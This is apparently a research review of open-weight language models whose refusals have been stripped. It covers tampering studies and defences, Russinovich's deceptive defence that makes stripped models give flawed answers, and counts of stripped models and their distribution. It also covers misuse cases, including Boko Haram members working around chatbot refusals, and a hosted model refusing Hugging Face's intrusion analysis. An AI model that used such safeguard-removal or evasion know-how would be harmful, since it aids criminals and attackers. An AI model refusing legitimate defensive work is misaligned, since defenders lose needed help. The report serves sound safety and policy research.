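They scored harm from 0 to 1, with higher scores for models that complied with harmful requests and gave specific, convincing answers. A model that complies but knows very little isn't much use to a criminal, so they rejected any tampered model whose score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning had fallen by more than a tenth. Without that limit, the version of one Qwen model with the highest harm score got only 18% on the test, down from 59%.

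All 21 models scored above 0.74 after the most effective tampering. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Some models started with higher scores than others, and one Mistral model already scored 0.64 before any tampering.

Differences between the families were small and inconsistent. Among the Qwen models, the post-trained models resisted tampering slightly better than the base models. With 4 billion parameters, for example, the average score after malicious tampering was 0.76 for the post-trained model and 0.84 for the base model, where lower is better. In the Llama family the base models did better, apparently because the post-trained models wrote better answers once they stopped refusing. A developer therefore can't assume that ordinary post-training will make refusals harder to remove.

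Retraining on harmless material also weakened refusals, but much less than malicious retraining did. The undefended Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.35 after harmless retraining and 0.85 after malicious retraining. A company could accidentally make a model less safe by adapting it to answer questions about the company's products.

### Stripped copies in circulation

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tested 20 modified models that other people had posted on Hugging Face, along with five originals, whereas Hossain and colleagues did their own tampering. He gave each model 50 harmful requests on subjects such as election disinformation, fraud and crime. On average, the originals answered 19.2% of the requests and the modified models answered 80.0%.

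Most of the modified models were not versions of the five originals, so this isn't quite a before-and-after comparison. One original was unusually permissive and answered 39% of the requests. The other four averaged about 14%, so excluding it makes the difference larger. Some of the requests concerned speech that only Chinese law restricts, so the 80% figure doesn't directly measure help with weapons or fraud. For harmful instructions, including fraud, the rate rose from almost nothing to more than 75%.

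The modified models still failed to answer a fifth of the requests on average. They refused especially often when asked for material expressing bias, perhaps because the people who strip refusals from models don't much care about that kind of request. An "uncensored" model may therefore still refuse some things. The two stripped models in the terrorism pilot also differed from each other.

Researchers knew in 2023 and 2024 that an open model's safeguards could be removed with little money or time. Sokhansanj cites one team that removed most of the safeguards from a model with 70 billion parameters for under $200, and another that did the same to a Llama 2 model in about an hour on a consumer graphics card.

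*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared newer and older releases from the same model families and found that refusals have not become uniformly harder to remove from newer models.

### What a stripped model loses

The ease of tampering matters because the damage to the model is usually modest. In Sokhansanj's test, about 3% of the modified models' responses were errors or nonsense, compared with none from the originals. For every model, Hossain and colleagues found highly harmful versions that kept at least 90% of the original's test score.

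Those results don't show that a stripped model is good at the harmful task. Young cites a study in which tampering raised compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47%, while the model's score on security tasks rose only from 46% to 50%. Tampering can also change behaviour unrelated to refusals. In another study Young cites, stripped models made more optimistic decisions on a task that the originals had never refused.

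A convincing answer can also be wrong. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) removed the refusals from eight open-weight models and asked them for hazardous chemical and biological procedures. An AI judge checked the answers for errors serious enough to make the procedure fail, and found them in 2% of the answers from Google's gemma-4-31B and 45% of those from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the training data, which may partly explain gpt-oss-20b's higher error rate, though the tampering or the model's modest size could also explain it.

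When a model's refusals have been removed, an expert might spot the errors in its answers, but a beginner probably wouldn't. The compliance rates in these tests therefore overstate what a beginner could do with the answers. They may understate what an expert could do, because an expert can ask again and correct mistakes.

### Whether size protects

A larger model could be safer because its refusals are harder to remove, or because fewer people have the computers to do it. The evidence that they are harder to remove is weak. Sokhansanj found no link between a modified model's size and how many requests it answered, and some models with 14 billion parameters matched or beat others with 70 billion. Hossain and colleagues tried one or two of their methods on larger models, which scored higher than their smaller relatives. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.93, compared with 0.83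 for the smaller one, and a Qwen model with 32 billion scored 0.86, compared with 0.81. The larger models probably scored higher because they write better answers.

Kimi K3 is a stronger test of the second reason. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published its weights in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 times as many as the largest model Hossain and colleagues tampered with. Even at half a byte per parameter, the file would take up 1.4 terabytes, about a hundred times as much as the smaller gpt-oss model, so hardly anyone can run it at home.

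K3's size therefore excludes most individuals, but a single person or company with enough hardware could remove its refusals and offer the result over the internet, and customers would need only an account. Researchers have already removed refusals from Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters. Such services seem to have been rare, at least until recently. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 available through OpenRouter, a large service that gives customers access to many companies' models.

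People who want to use K3 for hacking may not need to remove its refusals at all. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or from attacking a simulated company network. K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, and finished all of them in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps with their outer safeguards switched off for the test.

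The simulated network had nobody defending it, so a real company would be harder to attack. But these results also bear on prediction 4, because a hacker with enough computing power could use the original K3 and would have little reason to look for a stripped copy.

### Training refusals to survive tampering

Some developers try to build refusals that last. A common approach is to simulate tampering during training and adjust the model's weights until the refusals survive it. Hossain and colleagues tested the five published Llama versions that had such defences, then themselves applied seven defences to three models.

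TAR, the most successful of the published versions, reduced the worst harm score by 0.12. It also reduced the model's score on the knowledge test from about 45% to 18% before anyone had tampered with it, mostly because of wrong answers but partly because of answers in the wrong format. Few people would choose to use a model that had lost so much, and a developer who published one would give up most of the benefit of publishing it.

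Other defences looked better against a gentler attack, which used much less retraining and mostly harmless examples. Booster, for example, cut a Qwen model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. But against the full-strength attack, every defence tuned on the gentler one still left a score of at least 0.82. Such defences may help against accidents and half-hearted attempts, but they do little against a motivated user.

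Developers of defences tend to test them too leniently. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, developers often report that a defence survives thousands or tens of thousands of steps of retraining, but when other researchers test the same kinds of defence, the best survive several hundred.

Results are more encouraging against attackers who edit the weights directly instead of retraining the model. Young describes a defence that limited the fall in refusals to at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% in ordinary models. Another defence cut one attack's success rate from 88.7% to 18%, but Russinovich reports that an attacker who adapted to this second kind of defence raised the rate back to 65%. Defences designed against retraining helped little against editing, which still succeeded 79% to 98% of the time, compared with 99% for a model with no defence.

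A lock that holds against one method can therefore be nearly useless against another, and the attacker gets to choose.

### Giving attackers wrong answers

Russinovich, of Microsoft, assumes that attackers will succeed in removing the refusals. He trains the model to refuse harmful requests as before, but to give fluent answers containing a critical mistake if someone edits its refusals away. The table shows how often the AI judge found a fatal flaw in the answers that models gave to hazardous requests after their refusals were removed.

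| Model | No defence | Deceptive defence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14% | 20% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13% | 51% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 7% | 65% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45% | 73% |
| gemma-4-31B | 2% | 86% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 90% |

The defence failed on the smallest model and met Russinovich's standard on the other seven. The defence doesn't need to spoil every answer. If half the answers are wrong and nothing marks which ones, someone planning to follow a dangerous procedure has to check all of it, which takes the expertise the model was supposed to replace.

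Prediction 6 depends on how many would-be attackers are competent enough to use a model's help. This defence raises the competence they need without restricting access, which is a sensible aim because access seems so hard to prevent.

An attacker can recover some of the correct information by asking repeatedly and comparing the answers. Russinovich could reconstruct a fully usable procedure this way for 2 of 24 test requests with the best-protected model, and for 15 of 24 with Qwen3.5-27B. He weakened the defence further by retraining the best-protected model on answers from a different stripped model, without checking whether they were right. This reduced the share of fatally flawed answers from 83% to 30%.

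The defence also doesn't stop people who get past refusals with clever wording, because they leave the weights unchanged and so don't trigger the deception. It fails if an undefended version of the same model is public, so it can't protect models already released. A false chemical procedure might also injure whoever follows it, or people nearby. Russinovich says safe use would require closer supervision of the false answers than he has established.

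### Leaving dangerous material out

The defences described so far all leave the dangerous knowledge in the model. If the developer instead removes the relevant text before training, tampering can uncover much less. Someone can edit a model so that it no longer refuses to describe a particular chemical reaction, but the edit won't supply a reaction the model never learned. The attacker has to find the information elsewhere and add it to the model, and someone who already has the information needs the model less.

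Unlearning, which tries to delete knowledge from a trained model, is less dependable. Russinovich decided against it because attackers can often recover the supposedly deleted knowledge.

A model trained on filtered data may still be able to explain or apply the missing material if a user pastes a document containing it into a request. A capable model might also work out some of what is missing from the ordinary science it has learned. Filtering works best where the dangerous knowledge is specialised enough to remove without losing much useful knowledge.

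Hacking is a difficult case because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. When Moonshot developed Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3, it removed material about cyber attacks from the training data and practice tasks but kept general coding. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The failure rate doubled, but the model could still do most of the tasks and outperformed K3.

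That reduction is useful, but it probably doesn't show everything filtering can do. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is K3 with further post-training, so it may have kept much of what K3 had already learned about hacking. A developer who filtered the data from the beginning might achieve more. That developer would also have to keep improving the filter as its models became more capable, because K3.1 Pro's gain in general ability over K3 outweighed the effect of the material Moonshot removed.

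## How stripped models are made, copied and put to use

Laboratory tests show that people can remove a model's refusals, but not how many people do it, how soon after release, or who uses the result, which are the subjects of predictions 1 to 3. *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the AI security company 10a Labs (2026), provides the fullest evidence on these questions. It traces stripped models from the accounts that make them to the software that runs them.

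### Counting the models

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, that people use to label stripped models. It also went through everything published by 15 accounts known for making many such models. The search produced 17,727 candidates from January 2024 to early March 2026. GPT-5 then sorted the candidates and rejected about 30% as false matches.

| Type | Number found |
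|---|---|
| Original stripped models | 3,471 |
| Repackaged copies | 8,164 |
| Blends of several models | 547 |
| Datasets for malicious training | 178 |

10a Labs searched GitHub, the main site where programmers publish code, for applications involving stripped models. It narrowed 44,705 candidates to 1,643 that use a stripped model, recommend one or select one by default.

No person checked GPT-5's sorting, so the number of models it put in the wrong group is unknown. The search missed private collections and Chinese sites such as ModelScope. Each "model" in the count is a page on Hugging Face, and two pages can hold the same weights.

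Other counts differ because they define stripped models differently. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, trained software to recognise stripped models and found 11,598 among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. NPR, the American public radio network, reports that the number of models stripped by abliteration, a popular method, rose from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 by 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 for July 2026, based on three common labels. There are clearly thousands of stripped models, but a more exact number depends on the definition used.

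### Many producers, few redistributors

A newly stripped model is often too large for an ordinary laptop, so redistributors compress it by storing each parameter less precisely, which reduces its quality somewhat. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and about 4 gigabytes at half a byte. About 41% of the entries that 10a Labs found had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits a home computer.

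At least 1,055 accounts had produced an original stripped model, and 61% of them had published only one. Those one-time producers made less than a fifth of the originals, while the others averaged nearly seven each.

Repackaging is more concentrated than production. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, and the busiest alone made 36%, using a partly automated system that takes requests from the public. Only 24% of producers also repackage models, and 10a Labs saw no sign that producers and redistributors coordinate; redistributors take what producers have posted.

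Each original has 2.4 copies on average, but some producers' models are copied far more than others. One producer's 192 models account for about 1,800 copies, more than nine each. Everyone else's models average about 1.9.

Prediction 2 was that most users would download a finished copy and that a few redistributors would supply most of the downloads. The three busy accounts fit this pattern, but the number of copies they publish doesn't measure how often people download them. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a 2025 analysis of Hugging Face's complete download records, found that more than half of the site's 1.88 million models had fewer than 200 downloads each and together accounted for 2.4% of all downloads. A redistributor could therefore publish thousands of copies that hardly anyone downloads.

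The same analysis describes a surge in the popularity of accounts that compress and repackage open models of every kind, so this pattern is not limited to stripped models. The role of the three redistributors may reflect how open models usually reach home computers.

The other half of prediction 2 has better support. Lin and colleagues found an average of 15,461 downloads per stripped model, or about 179 million in total. If the 1,055 known producers made up as much as a fifth of all users, there would be only about 5,300 users, averaging some 34,000 downloads each. Automated systems inflate these figures by repeatedly downloading the same old models, but surely not enough to explain an average that high.

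That calculation leaves out people who strip a model for themselves and never publish it. Nobody has counted them, but there are probably more than there used to be, because stripping a model has become much easier.

### When removal became easier

Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals required a working knowledge of its internals. That November, producers began using a free program by the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann that automates the job. It can finish in a few minutes, according to NPR. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that work once done by a senior data scientist now needs only a $400 laptop.

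The program's release is close to a natural experiment, because stripping models suddenly became easier while the models and the websites stayed much the same. Producers published about 89 original stripped models a month in the 22 months before the program appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Those who used the program were also more likely to continue, as 49% of them published only one model, compared with 69% to 75% of those who retrained models.

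The program doesn't account for all of the increase. By early 2026, producers were using it for 54% of new originals. If that share held for the whole period, they made about 183 models a month with it and about 155 by other means, which is still far more than 89. Producers may have used the program for some of the 155 too, because a fifth of all the originals carry no sign of how they were made. But supply was already growing. Lin and colleagues, who define stripped models more broadly, counted 42 new ones in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025.

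The way 10a Labs collected its data may also exaggerate the jump. Models made with the program often have its name in their titles, so a keyword search finds them easily. 10a Labs searched only once, so it missed any model whose owner had already deleted it, and owners had had more time to delete older models. Neither problem could explain the rise from zero to 132 models made with the program in its first month.

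Programmers published about 30 new applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before Weidmann's program could have had any effect.

10a Labs links that growth to Ollama, a free program that downloads a model from its own library and runs it with a single command. About 43% of the applications mention Ollama in their instructions, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of stripped models is used in 30% of the applications, and 10a Labs attributes this mainly to the family's place in Ollama's library. Only about 7% use models from the producer with 1,800 copies on Hugging Face.

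Prediction 3 was that making refusals easier to remove would increase the supply of stripped models more than their use, and that making the models easier to download would increase their use. The timing fits this prediction, but we need to address three other explanations before concluding that distribution matters more than the difficulty of removal.

**Delayed effects.** The growth in 2025 could have come from an earlier drop in the difficulty of stripping models. In a 2024 paper, Andrew Arditi and colleagues showed that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused, and programmers may have needed a year to make use of the stripped models that followed. Weidmann's program could also have effects that haven't appeared yet. 10a Labs stopped collecting data about four months after the program came out, and NPR reports that the program had become more popular on GitHub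 since February 2026.

**Better base models.** Chinese models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen family, were the starting point for 1% of new stripped models in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, as applications were taking off. If the newer models were good enough to build on, programmers had a reason unrelated to Ollama to write applications. But so many applications rely on a single family with a convenient place in the library, which counts against this explanation.

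The fivefold increase in applications built on stripped models may only reflect general growth. By mid-2025, programmers were writing more AI applications of every kind, often with AI's help, and Ollama had made ordinary models easier to run too. If applications built on ordinary models also increased fivefold, the increase needs no explanation specific to stripped models. 10a Labs didn't compare the two, so this explanation is the hardest to dismiss.

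Applications are also an indirect measure of use, since many are probably hobby projects with hardly any users. The 1,643 applications have about 11,600 GitHub stars (the site's equivalent of bookmarks), or about seven each. Without the 109 that use the most-copied producer's models, the average falls below five.

Applications were already multiplying before the surge in new stripped models, so the surge wasn't necessary for their growth. Whether it added any users is unknown. Testing that part of prediction 3 would require monthly download figures for stripped models from before and after November 2025, which 10a Labs did not publish.

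### How soon after release

The table gives three dated cases from 2025 and 2026. Each gap is a maximum, because someone may have posted an earlier version that no journalist noticed.

| Model | Parameters | Weights available | Altered version public | Longest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | about 20 billion | August 2025 | August 2025 | under 2 weeks |
| GLM-5.3 | 743 billion | 25 August 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 6 days |
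| Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 3 trillion | by 4 November 2026 (planned) | by 11 November 2026 | 18 days |

The smallest of the three is a borderline case, because removing refusals was one result of the work but not its whole purpose. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* describes how Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech, returned OpenAI's model to something like its state before post-training.

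Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a clearer example. noze's *GLM-5.3*, on an Italian technology site, dates the release of the weights to 25 August. The following Monday, an American startup launched a stripped version as a product, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the least certain case. Moonshot announced it on 24 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). By 11 November, Stokel-Walker had found an account on Hugging Face advertising an "unrestricted" version. The gap between the weights' release and this discovery was a week if Moonshot waited until its deadline, and could have been as long as 18 days if it published them on the day of the announcement. The advertisement also doesn't prove that the refusals are gone.

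Prediction 1 was that popular models would lose their refusals within days or weeks, and that models few people can run would last longer. All three models did lose their refusals that quickly, but the cases don't support the second part, since two of the largest open-weight models in the world lost theirs within 18 days. But these two are unusual because both were famous for their skill at programming, which attracts the people best able to alter them. Journalists also tend not to write about models that nobody has stripped. A fair test would begin with a list of all the year's releases and record the time between each model's release and its first stripped version.

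The work of stripping a small model is hardly an obstacle any more. One producer used Weidmann's program on models from 72 families in 79 days, nearly one new family a day.

A model's size matters more after it has been stripped, when people want to run it. Even heavily compressed, GLM-5.3 would fill about 370 gigabytes, so most people would have to pay a company to run a stripped version. Venice.ai sells access to both mainstream and stripped models, including one stripped model at 20 cents per million input tokens. It also paid the creator of a popular stripped family to make a new model with 24 billion parameters. Other people then posted 73 repackaged copies of that model on Hugging Face, where they are free to download.

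These gaps are short compared with the time that open models take to catch up with the best hosted ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) puts that lag at less than a year. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the strongest hosted models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, reports that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind five months after the company announced the first model able to build sophisticated software exploits by itself. If an open model takes months to reach a given level and someone can strip it in six days, its refusals add very little to the time defenders have.

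### What takedowns achieve

One of the three big redistributors, whose 936 copies made up 11% of the total, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. It is unclear whether the platform or the owner removed the profile and models.

10a Labs concludes that the models are still available as copies elsewhere. It didn't repeat its search to check, but this is very likely. The redistributor had compressed models that other people had posted from their own accounts, without stripping any itself, and anyone with ordinary software could compress them again. Removing a producer doesn't eliminate the models either, because the redistributors' copies stay up.

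If the three busiest redistributors all disappeared, nearly 4,000 repackaged copies would remain, along with the originals. People might still notice, since the largest account makes copies on request and replacing it would take some time. 10a Labs calls redistribution the narrowest point in the supply chain, which accurately describes the counts. But the three accounts are large because they are efficient, and no one has shown that others couldn't take over their work.

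Closing whole accounts would also remove many ordinary models. The third-largest redistributor has published more than 26,000 models, and 10a Labs identified 364 of them as copies of stripped models. That is about 1.4%, although 10a Labs' table gives the share as 6%.

Hugging Face has acted against individual models, but not consistently. Its rules forbid models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers or produce malicious code, though a creator can easily satisfy such a rule by changing a model's description. Early in October 2026 it took down a stripped GLM-5.3 that its creator had explicitly marketed for cyber attacks. A month later, Stokel-Walker found another stripped GLM-5.3 from the same creator on the site, available to anyone who accepted some conditions, along with models that other creators advertised for attacks. The company didn't respond when asked why it had removed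 only one.

Lin and colleagues found that only 16.5% of stripped models carried Hugging Face's warning label for content unsuitable for some audiences.

Alan Woodward, the cybersecurity professor who had commented on the British survey of children, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the results on a mass scale was another matter. This is the strongest argument for takedowns, which might deter people who would try only the first search result, as some of Napster's users drifted away when its library shrank. If so, Ollama's library may be a better target for takedowns than Hugging Face, because so many applications depend on one model family it lists.

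Takedowns can do little against someone more persistent. Weidmann is already preparing ways to keep his program available if the platforms stop hosting it, and one file-sharing site advertises copies of open models as impossible to take down.

### What the applications are for

About 37% of the applications are general chatbots, 16% are cybersecurity tools, and another 16% process documents. Sexual role-play and storytelling account for about 6%, less than the reputation of these models might suggest.

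10a Labs classed 411 of 1,643 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Neither figure measures crime, since the malicious group includes tools for hacking and fraud but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could cover a good deal of legal material. Only nine of the applications were dedicated malware generators, and a program designed to be malicious may never be used to attack anyone.

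The label "ambiguous" is equally hard to interpret, because 10a Labs used it for anything that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes and had no category for harmless applications. A program that summarises a lawyer's murder files and one that helps a stalker draft messages would both be labelled ambiguous. Both percentages come from the same unchecked AI classification, so a different classifier or a slightly different definition could change them substantially.

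### Why people make them

Some people strip models because ordinary ones refuse too much. In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Boudier writes in *Be Ready Before the Attack* (2026) that its staff first tried to analyse the intrusion with leading hosted models but couldn't, because the work meant submitting large amounts of real attack material. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that the hosted model refused and the company turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai.

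Refusals are a problem when they hinder someone investigating a break-in. But GLM-5.2 as Z.ai released it is not a stripped model, so the episode is better evidence for open models with moderate refusals, or for hosted companies giving verified defenders more freedom, than for removing refusals altogether. Boudier also works for Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models.

The startup that stripped GLM-5.3 makes a similar case, offering its model for offensive security work and for testing the defences of other systems. It says the model still won't produce text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm. According to 商傳媒, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected that an American firm was turning dangerous abilities into a product without any regulation.

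Samuel Hunter, a scientist at an American counterterrorism research centre, told NPR that police might also use a stripped model to simulate possible terrorist attacks. He worried about the models' manner as much as the information they gave. He had seen some cheerfully encourage a plan for a bomb, which could push an isolated person further towards violence.

Weidmann objects to refusals on principle. He compares AI models to search engines and says that removing refusals merely "turns a model into an answering machine". In his view, a handful of companies now decide what everyone else may ask, and if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay in power permanently.

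In *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China*, Wright (2026) argues that American fears about open-weight models are at least as much about competition at home as about safety. Anthropic, which published the warning about GLM-5.3, sells hosted models that compete with it. In July, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued for open weights in a public letter. Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face endorsed the letter, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not. Nvidia has an interest too, since people who run their own models need chips.

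The argument about power is a good reason to let people run and adjust their own models, but a weaker defence of removing every refusal. A reader who resents a company's prudishness about sex or politics gains nothing from the model also helping with nerve gas, and current methods seldom let the producer remove one kind of refusal and keep the other. Arditi, whose research made the most popular method possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

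## Recorded misuse and the tools behind it

Most of the people known to have consulted AI before an attack used ChatGPT, although anyone can download a model with its refusals removed. Someone planning harm can ask a hosted model questions it doesn't refuse, persuade it to answer questions it normally refuses, or switch to an open-weight model without refusals. Predictions 4 to 6 depend partly on which option people choose. The records overrepresent hosted models because companies can log what their customers ask, but use on a private laptop goes unrecorded.

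### Attacks and plots

*The Next Paradigm Shattering Threat* (Wells, 2024) reports that in late 2023 Tech Against Terrorism found little evidence of terrorists using generative AI systematically, and that its examples were mostly propaganda. By July 2026, the organisation's incident tracker had recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI gave practical help with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths (Tech Against Terrorism, *AI Terrorism Blind Spot*, 2026).

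The announcement doesn't break the cases down by tool, so it can't show how many involved a stripped model. Some of the attackers would presumably have killed people without a chatbot, so a link to a death doesn't mean that AI caused it. The tracker covers only public cases, which leaves out any that security agencies keep secret.

*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes a sharp rise in such use that year. Part of the rise was inevitable, because as more people use chatbots for everyday tasks, more attackers will have used one too, whether or not it helped them.

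The table covers the cases with the most public detail. Most of the detail on the individual attackers comes from *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), by the German broadcaster DW, and from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology.

| Case | Tool | How they came to it | What limited them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle, 2021: plan to kill the Queen | Companion chatbot | Unknown | Arrest at the castle |
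| Las Vegas, January 2025: explosion in which the perpetrator died | ChatGPT | Unknown | Reportedly looked for public information |
| California, 2025: suspected arson | ChatGPT | Unknown | Known requests were for images and legal information |
| Israel, March 2025: alleged attempted attack by a 16-year-old | ChatGPT | Unknown | Arrest and charges |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025: school stabbing by a 16-year-old | ChatGPT | Unknown | Unknown |
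| New York, June 2025: explosive device thrown onto subway tracks | Unnamed AI tool | Unknown | Arrest |
| British Columbia, February 2026: school shooting | ChatGPT | Unknown | OpenAI's safety team raised concerns, but the company didn't contact local police |
| Nigeria, about 2023 to 2025: Boko Haram attacks | Six hosted services, with some refusals worked around | Foreign jihadist trainers | Only selected members had access |
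| Large cyber attack, 2025 | Claude Code, Anthropic's hosted coding assistant | Unknown | Anthropic intercepted it |
| Sexual role-play involving children on the app Muah.AI | Stripped open-weight models, run by the app | Signed up for the app | App rules, which some users tried to evade |

Reports name the tool in five of the individual cases from 2025 and 2026, and it was ChatGPT in all five. The help it gave was often unremarkable. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 886*, the Las Vegas suspect reportedly used it to search for publicly available information, including the rules on fireworks. The Finnish teenager used it to prepare and to write a manifesto. According to Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, the shooter in British Columbia allegedly planned the attack with ChatGPT.

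Hosted models may not have refused much of this. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested ten chatbots while posing as 13-year-old boys who wanted to commit violence. The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that on average the chatbots helped about three quarters of the time and discouraged the plan in only 12% of cases. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot benchmark, models refused most requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives or obtaining guns, which involve some of the simplest kinds of attack.

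The attacks only loosely fit prediction 4, about people choosing tools with no barrier, because ChatGPT does refuse some requests. For these users, it may have been more like a filter that let the page through than a website that ignored the age-check law. But the attacks don't contradict the prediction, since none of those in the table is known to have involved a model stripped of its refusals.

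### An armed group with a training programme

The fullest account of how offenders learned to use AI comes from northeast Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two main factions. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that the factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek for help with weapons and tactics, and to review past attacks. Meta and DeepSeek also publish open-weight models, but the former members described accounts and paid subscriptions, so the factions probably used the hosted versions.

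Foreign operatives, some linked to the Islamic State, trained selected commanders between 2023 and 2025. According to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, one session had 30 to 50 leaders and fighters, and a former member remembered the trainers using a projector. The trainers also supplied laptops and subscriptions. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that teams of five to 20 people then put the commanders' questions to the models. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools and passed their questions up the chain of command.

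This is much more organised than one British child telling another to enter a false birthday, but in both cases a few people learned a method that helped many others. The ordinary fighters got answers without learning how to get past a refusal, much like people who download a model with its refusals already removed.

The models sometimes refused, but the former members called this manageable. Trained users knew ways around refusals and asked the foreign trainers for help when those failed. They also tried the same question on different models and changed accounts if a company blocked one. Refusals didn't stop the group, but getting past them took training, equipment and outside support. A lone 16-year-old may have none of these, so refusals may not be equally useless against everyone.

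HSToday notes that Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. The former members credited AI with more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. They may be right, but the group also had visiting trainers and years of fighting experience, which could explain the improvement. Most of the evidence is from 2024, and AI companies say their safeguards have improved a lot since then.

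The interviews also suggest why a model with its refusals removed might not have appealed to them. In 2024, one small enough to run on a laptop would have been weaker than the hosted services they already paid for, and those services answered often enough.

### Stripped models in criminal services

Stripped models are easier to find in services that people advertise. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin and colleagues set out to measure the use of these models in cybercrime, so they first had to identify models without safeguards. They gathered 17,104 candidates from Hugging Face, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored". They trained software on 2,436 models whose status they had established, half with safeguards and half without, and used it to classify the others by their descriptions and ancestry. For example, if someone had retrained a model on a collection of harmful text,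 the software could flag it as probably uncensored even if nothing in its description indicated this.

In a check, 84 models that the software had classed as uncensored answered 69% of harmful questions on average, compared with 23% for 22 models with safeguards.

The software's total of 11,598 overstates the number of distinct stripped models. Three quarters of the entries (8,647) are compressed copies, and some of the others never had refusals to remove, including Mistral-7B-v0.1, the most downloaded model on the list. Seven ordinary releases from Mistral and EleutherAI make up about 40% of the list's 179 million downloads. The remaining 107 million or so are far more than the producers of stripped models could plausibly account for, so prediction 2 still holds. But people who downloaded Mistral-7B-v0.1 were choosing a model without a barrier, which is what many people would do under prediction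 4.

To find out who was using the models, Lin and colleagues searched directories of AI tools and identified 52 web applications that ran on models from their list. Thirty-seven offered sexual role-play, 15 uncensored chat and 10 help with hacking or malicious code, and some offered more than one. The researchers treat the sexual services as cybercrime, although many of them may be legal. They document what the applications offer but don't show whether anyone used the hacking tools to break into a computer.

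Muah.AI is the most troubling example. It had more than 14,000 active users and ran two models whose refusals had been removed, under names that hid where the models came from. Journalists had reported that it offered role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse. The app had begun removing such prompts, but some of the prompts' creators looked for ways around its rules. Users only had to sign up, without removing any refusals themselves or even knowing that such models existed.

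There was much less on criminal forums. Lin and colleagues searched three of them for the names of uncensored models and found 16,106 listings, but only 32 were about such models. Twenty of those promoted applications, including WormGPT, a chatbot sold for crime. WormGPT reportedly ran on GPT-J, one of the EleutherAI models that never had refusals. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to set up a similar service at home. The search would have missed anyone who discussed an uncensored model without naming it.

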